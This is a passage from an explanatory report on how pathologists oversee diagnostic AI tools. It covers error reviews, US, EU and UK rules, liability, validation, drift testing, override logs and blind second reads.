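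The team estimated harm from records rather than observing it. They also could not compare IGUANA's rate of missed disease with a pathologist's, because a pathologist's diagnosis was the reference standard.

The number of errors depends on the cut-off. The 220 missed slides were about 10% of all abnormal slides, so the error review must have used a less cautious cut-off than the one that catches 99% of them. At the 99% cut-off, IGUANA would have missed only about 21 abnormal slides, but it would also have sent almost half of the normal slides to a pathologist, compared with about 4% in the error review. A hospital would need to know which cut-off it was getting before relying on either figure.

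### Should a pathologist review every result?

The best argument for routine review is that pathologists and AI often make different mistakes. IGUANA's misses included a rare type of bowel cancer and granulomas, which are small clusters of immune cells that the model was not trained to detect. On one slide, its overlay correctly marked a small area of abnormal glands in red, but the model classified the slide as normal because the many normal glands outweighed them. A pathologist who looked at the overlay would have had a good chance of catching this error. Even a strong model can fail in these ways on a new type of case, and these failures can't be predicted from its average accuracy.

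Oversight can also make diagnosis less accurate, because pathologists sometimes reject good advice. If the model is much more accurate than they are, they can introduce more errors than they stop, as in the example with 27 errors instead of 20. Review also takes time that pathologists could spend on harder cases. At the 99% setting, clearing normal biopsies automatically would save them from reviewing up to a third of the bowel slides, though nobody has tested whether they would then diagnose the rest more accurately.

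The evidence supports keeping pathologist review where the AI performs worse than pathologists or about as well, as in the liver and larynx studies. The evidence for review is less convincing where the AI clearly performs better, but few such cases exist, and the AIM-NASH study tested only tightly restricted review.

The value of oversight may also differ between two outputs of the same tool. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a prostate AI that found all 109 slides with cancer but gave the reference grade on only 57 of them. A reviewer could not have improved cancer detection on those 109 slides, and could only have overruled a correct result, but could have corrected up to 52 grades, as well as three false alarms on other slides. For a tool like this, a laboratory could let pathologists change grades freely but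 require a second opinion before they dismiss a cancer that the AI has flagged. This would protect against wrongly dismissed cancers, but it would also mean more second opinions on false alarms.

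## What rules govern pathologist oversight, and how are errors found after a tool is in use?

A laboratory cannot let a model report normal biopsies without a pathologist just because the model does well in tests. The terms of a tool's authorisation also limit its use, and in the US they leave the diagnosis to the pathologist. Once the tool is in use, the laboratory is largely responsible for finding its errors. A log of the pathologist's overrides is the easiest record to keep, but it doesn't include errors the pathologist accepted.

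### What US rules ask of the pathologist

When the FDA authorised Paige Prostate in September 2021, it created a new class of software that helps users evaluate whole-slide images. Galen Second Read, another prostate cancer tool, joined that class in January 2025, according to *AI in the Pathology Lab*, a review by the consultancy Innolitics. Another Innolitics review, *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), counts 51 AI devices that the FDA had authorised in pathology-related fields by April 2026, of which only seven analyse whole-slide images.

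The eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology* sets the federal rule for this class. The label must describe the software as an adjunct to normal practice and instruct users to combine it with a complete standard evaluation of the slide image. A pathologist who looks only at the areas the AI has marked is not following the label. A tool that cleared normal bowel biopsies without a pathologist reading them, as IGUANA might, would not meet these terms either.

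Manufacturers must describe situations in which the software may fail, test it with several scanners, and compare users' performance with and without it. The rule does not require them to measure how often users reject a wrong result.

Albert (2025) reports that laboratories must fully validate an AI tool even if the FDA has authorised it. Hanna, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology*, found no formal guidelines for pathology laboratories on how to do this and proposed recommendations for the College of American Pathologists (CAP). The college's AI committee planned to submit a fuller guide to a journal in 2026.

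CAP also accredits laboratories, and its requirements now make digital pathology part of a laboratory's quality system. Its examples of what to monitor include scanning failures and differences between glass and digital readings (College of American Pathologists, 2026). These checks can detect a bad image but not an AI tool's wrong diagnosis of a good image.

### What EU and UK rules ask

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

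- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

In a diagnostic tool, a rule like AIM-NASH's, which keeps the tool's score when it is within one point of the pathologist's, would be hard to reconcile with the power to override. But Article 14 sets no target for how many errors overseers should catch. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address how design and working context cause the bias.

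The laboratory also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the tool, suspend its use if it may present a risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies to diagnostic devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private laboratory could therefore use an unchanged older tool for years without Article 14 applying.

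Until 2028, the main EU law for these tools is the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on human samples. It requires manufacturers to evaluate a device's performance before sale and monitor it afterwards. An independent body must generally also assess software that diagnoses cancer. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices requiring such an assessment count as high-risk under the AI Act.

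The duties for 2028 could still change. The Commission had proposed making much of the AI Act inapplicable to medical and diagnostic devices, but the Council and Parliament rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But a new paragraph, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where device law protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects a planned revision of device law to settle much of its overlap with the AI Act (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

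In the UK, the Royal College of Pathologists' *House of Lords Science & Technology Committee consultation* (2026) calls for local checks before hospitals deploy a tool and for monitoring afterwards. To justify both, it cites a review of 26 pathology AI products with regulatory approval, which found public evidence of clinical validation for only half. Manufacturers had typically funded or written the studies, and only 15% of the studies included data from UK patients.

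### Who answers for a wrong report?

The pathologist who signs a report is professionally responsible for it, whether they accepted the AI's result or overrode it. This is expected to continue, according to an opinion article in The Pathologist. Legal liability is less simple. Courts generally ask whether the pathologist met the standard of a competent colleague, so a wrong diagnosis is not automatically negligent. A patient may also have a claim against the laboratory or the manufacturer.

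| What happened | Questions for the pathologist | Questions for others |
|---|---|---|
| The pathologist accepted a wrong result | Did they examine the whole slide, as the label requires? | Did the manufacturer disclose this weakness? Had the laboratory tested the tool on its own scanner? |
| The pathologist overrode a right result | Did they have a good reason, and should they have ordered a stain or asked a colleague? | Did the display show clearly what the AI had found? |
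| The AI read the tissue correctly, but the report was wrong | Did they check the result against the patient's history? | Did someone mislabel the sample? |

The last row follows an example from Chatzistamou (2026), in *The Most Important AI Skill?*. An algorithm correctly finds cancer in a lymph node, but the node came from a different part of the body than the report assumed, an error that even a perfect reading of the slide could not have prevented.

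In the US, a pathologist who misses a cancer has a weak defence in pointing to the AI's benign result, because under the label, they must evaluate the complete image. Overriding a correct result carries a different legal risk, because it leaves a record that the software flagged a cancer and the pathologist dismissed it. Fear of that record could push pathologists to accept flags they would otherwise reject.

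How courts and regulators should divide liability is unsettled. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices in the UK, asked in *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions* (2025) how to distribute it among developers, suppliers and users. In its reply, the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) called for a clear allocation between manufacturers, healthcare providers and clinicians. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It may make claims against manufacturers easier, but courts will still have to decide what counts as a defect in a tool that is wrong on a known share of slides.

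### Testing a tool before use

The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston tested a prostate tool from the company Ibex on 318 slides from its own archive. The department chair chose a range of grades, small cancers and benign tissue that resembles cancer, and reviewed every slide to confirm the original diagnosis. Albert reports these results:

| Slides | AI rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
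| 104 malignant | 91% high probability of cancer, the rest medium | No cancer rated low |
| 214 benign | Two rated high | 99% specificity |

The laboratory counted both high and medium ratings as positive when calculating sensitivity, which gave 100%, but counted only high ratings as positive when calculating specificity. Benign slides rated medium also take up pathologists' time, and Albert does not report how many there were. The tool missed none of the 104 cancers, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The test shows that the tool works on Galveston's slides, but it does not show how the department's pathologists respond when the tool is wrong.

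A laboratory should run this kind of test with the scanner it will use for patients. According to *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?* (Allerton, 2026), the Digital Pathology Association recommends validating the scanner and the algorithm separately. If the results are poor, the laboratory can then tell which of the two caused them.

### Testing it again

A tool's performance can change after validation. Hanna, who chairs CAP's AI committee, told Albert in an interview that these changes can be sudden or gradual. A new laboratory computer system can disrupt almost every case at once, which staff will notice. A slightly different stain or patient population may alter only a few results.

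At the University of Pittsburgh, where Hanna works, staff run controls every day on a tool that measures stains, and check that tool and other models every month. They also test the models that detect certain bacteria and prostate cancer on a standard set of cases with known answers, and aim to repeat this test at least every six months.

What such a test can detect depends on where in the process it starts.

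| What the laboratory repeats | What the test can detect |
|---|---|
| Run stored images through the tool | A change in the software |
| Scan the same glass slides again | A change in the software or scanner |
| Cut, stain and scan new sections from stored tissue | A change in the software, scanner, stain or section thickness |
| Test recent patients' slides with confirmed diagnoses | All of these, and a change in the patients |

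A daily run on stored images will not detect a scanner that went out of focus that morning, because the images were scanned earlier. Li (2026), in *Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence*, recommends regular scanner calibration with colour targets and focus slides. After a planned change, such as a new scanner or stain supplier, the laboratory should repeat the relevant test before using the tool on patients again.

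The control set also has to be large enough. If a new stain changes the AI's result on 5% of slides, a set of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one affected slide:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

It takes 59 slides to raise the chance to 95%. Fewer may be enough if staff compare the model's raw scores instead of its final diagnoses, because scores can shift on many slides before any score crosses a threshold.

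### Why override logs are not enough

An override log records each case in which the pathologist replaced the AI's result. It can reveal a type of tissue on which the AI often fails, or a pathologist who disagrees with it far more than colleagues do. It cannot show how many errors got through. These two invented laboratories would have identical logs:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
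| AI-assisted cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong AI results | 42 | 80 |
| Wrong results that pathologists override | 40 | 40 |
| Right results that pathologists override | 10 | 10 |
| **Overrides in the log** | **50** | **50** |
| Wrong results that pathologists accept | 2 | 40 |

Pathologists catch 95% of the AI's errors in laboratory A but only half in laboratory B. A falling override rate is hard to interpret because the AI may have improved or the pathologists may have stopped checking.

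Casu (2026), in *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, recommends tracking each time the pathologist or the AI overturned the other, and which was right. Casu, the chief medical officer of a company that makes pathology software, also suggests that pathologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's. The log would then also show when pathologists changed their opinion afterward, but it would still not show mistakes that both made.

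Later biopsies and operations can expose some of these shared mistakes. If a surgeon removes a prostate, the laboratory can compare the grade in the whole organ with the grade from the biopsy. But patients with a benign biopsy rarely have surgery, so this check is weakest for missed cancers. Results can also differ because a later biopsy sampled a different spot or the disease progressed, so someone has to look at the original slide again before calling the first diagnosis an error.

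### Blind second reads

The most direct way to find accepted errors is to give a random sample of accepted cases to a second pathologist who sees neither the AI's output nor the first report. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

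With 300 cases and no errors, the true rate is below about 1%. The limit rises if the second reader finds errors.

| Errors found in 300 cases | Rate in the sample | Upper limit for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

An error rate below 1% can still affect many patients. If a laboratory accepts 20,000 AI results a year, finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be compatible with almost 200 errors a year.

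The calculation also assumes that the second reader recognises every error. If they recognise only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 limits the true error rate to about 1.2%. For a grade on which experts often disagree, one second opinion cannot settle who was right, so a panel should review the disagreements.

The laboratory should sample from the cases where the error it fears most could occur. If half of the accepted cases are benign reports, a random sample of 300 contains about 150 of them. Finding no missed cancers in those 150 limits the rate of missed cancers among benign reports to about 2%. To lower that limit to 1%, the laboratory would have to draw all 300 cases from the benign reports.

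Blind re-reading is a poor way to detect drift, because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%, a laboratory would need to re-read about 2,300 cases in each of the two periods it compares. Running the same control slides repeatedly can reveal a change in the tool much sooner. Laboratories can use blind re-reading to estimate how many errors reach patients.

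Laboratories could build these reads into reviews they should already be doing. CAP updated its guideline on diagnostic errors in 2026, and *CAP Publishes New Guidance on Measuring, Managing A.P. Errors* (2026) summarises its main advice as structured, documented and timely case review. An ordinary review would only need to add a random sample of cases with accepted AI results and a reader who cannot see those results.

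### What laboratories and databases have published

Disagreement rates in research studies range from under 2% for AIM-NASH to 32% in the larynx study, but the tasks and definitions of disagreement differ too much for a laboratory to treat either rate as normal.

Albert describes how Pittsburgh monitors its tools but gives no override rates or drift results. In the same article, the radiologist Judy Wawira Gichoya argues that AI is not being monitored in real use, including how tired or busy staff respond to it. Doctors at Gichoya's hospital largely ignored a tool that warned of bleeding in the brain, because it often flagged patients who had just had surgery, when some blood is expected.

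Incident databases cannot fill this gap by themselves. The FDA publishes reports of device malfunctions and injuries in a database called MAUDE, but nobody can calculate an error rate from these reports without knowing how many slides the tool analysed. AI errors that a pathologist accepted are also unlikely to reach such a database, because a missed cancer discovered years later looks like an ordinary misdiagnosis unless someone checks what the AI reported at the time.

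### What to log for a graph model

To reconstruct a graph model's error, a laboratory needs the graph settings as well as the slide and the final score, because the same slide can produce a different graph if the nucleus detector or edge rule has changed. None of the US or EU provisions described above lists graph settings, so the laboratory would have to ask the developer to record them.

| What to log | Which error it can reveal |
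|---|---|
| Versions of the nucleus detector, the GNN and any foundation model | An update to one part that the others were not trained for |
| Nuclei per square millimetre of tissue, by cell type | A detector that misses nuclei after a stain change |
| Edge rule, with its radius in micrometres, and the scan's magnification | Edges that reach only half as far as intended |
| Average edges per node, and the share of nodes with none | A graph that has broken into fragments |
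| Which patches or nuclei entered the graph | A lesion that the model never analysed |
| Raw score and uncertainty, as well as the final grade | A gradual shift towards a threshold |
| Each correction, with the labels and score before and after | A mistaken correction that spread to other tissue |

A change in some of these numbers can be an early sign of a problem. Suppose a laboratory's colon biopsies usually average about 5,000 detected nuclei per square millimetre, and the average falls to 4,200 in the week after a new batch of stain arrives. Patients' tissue is unlikely to have changed that much in a week, so staff have a reason to check the detector before anyone has found a wrong diagnosis. Each type of biopsy needs its own baseline because normal counts differ between organs and diseases.

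Laboratories also need to keep these records for longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because a later biopsy may reveal a cancer only after several years. Li notes that some institutions delete slide images after three to six months, while CAP requires laboratories to keep the glass slides for at least ten years. A laboratory could rescan the old slide, but a new scan can produce a different graph and score, as AIM-NASH's repeat scans sometimes did. Keeping the original graph with the report would let an investigator see exactly what the model analysed, and a list of nodes and edges generally takes up far less space than the image.
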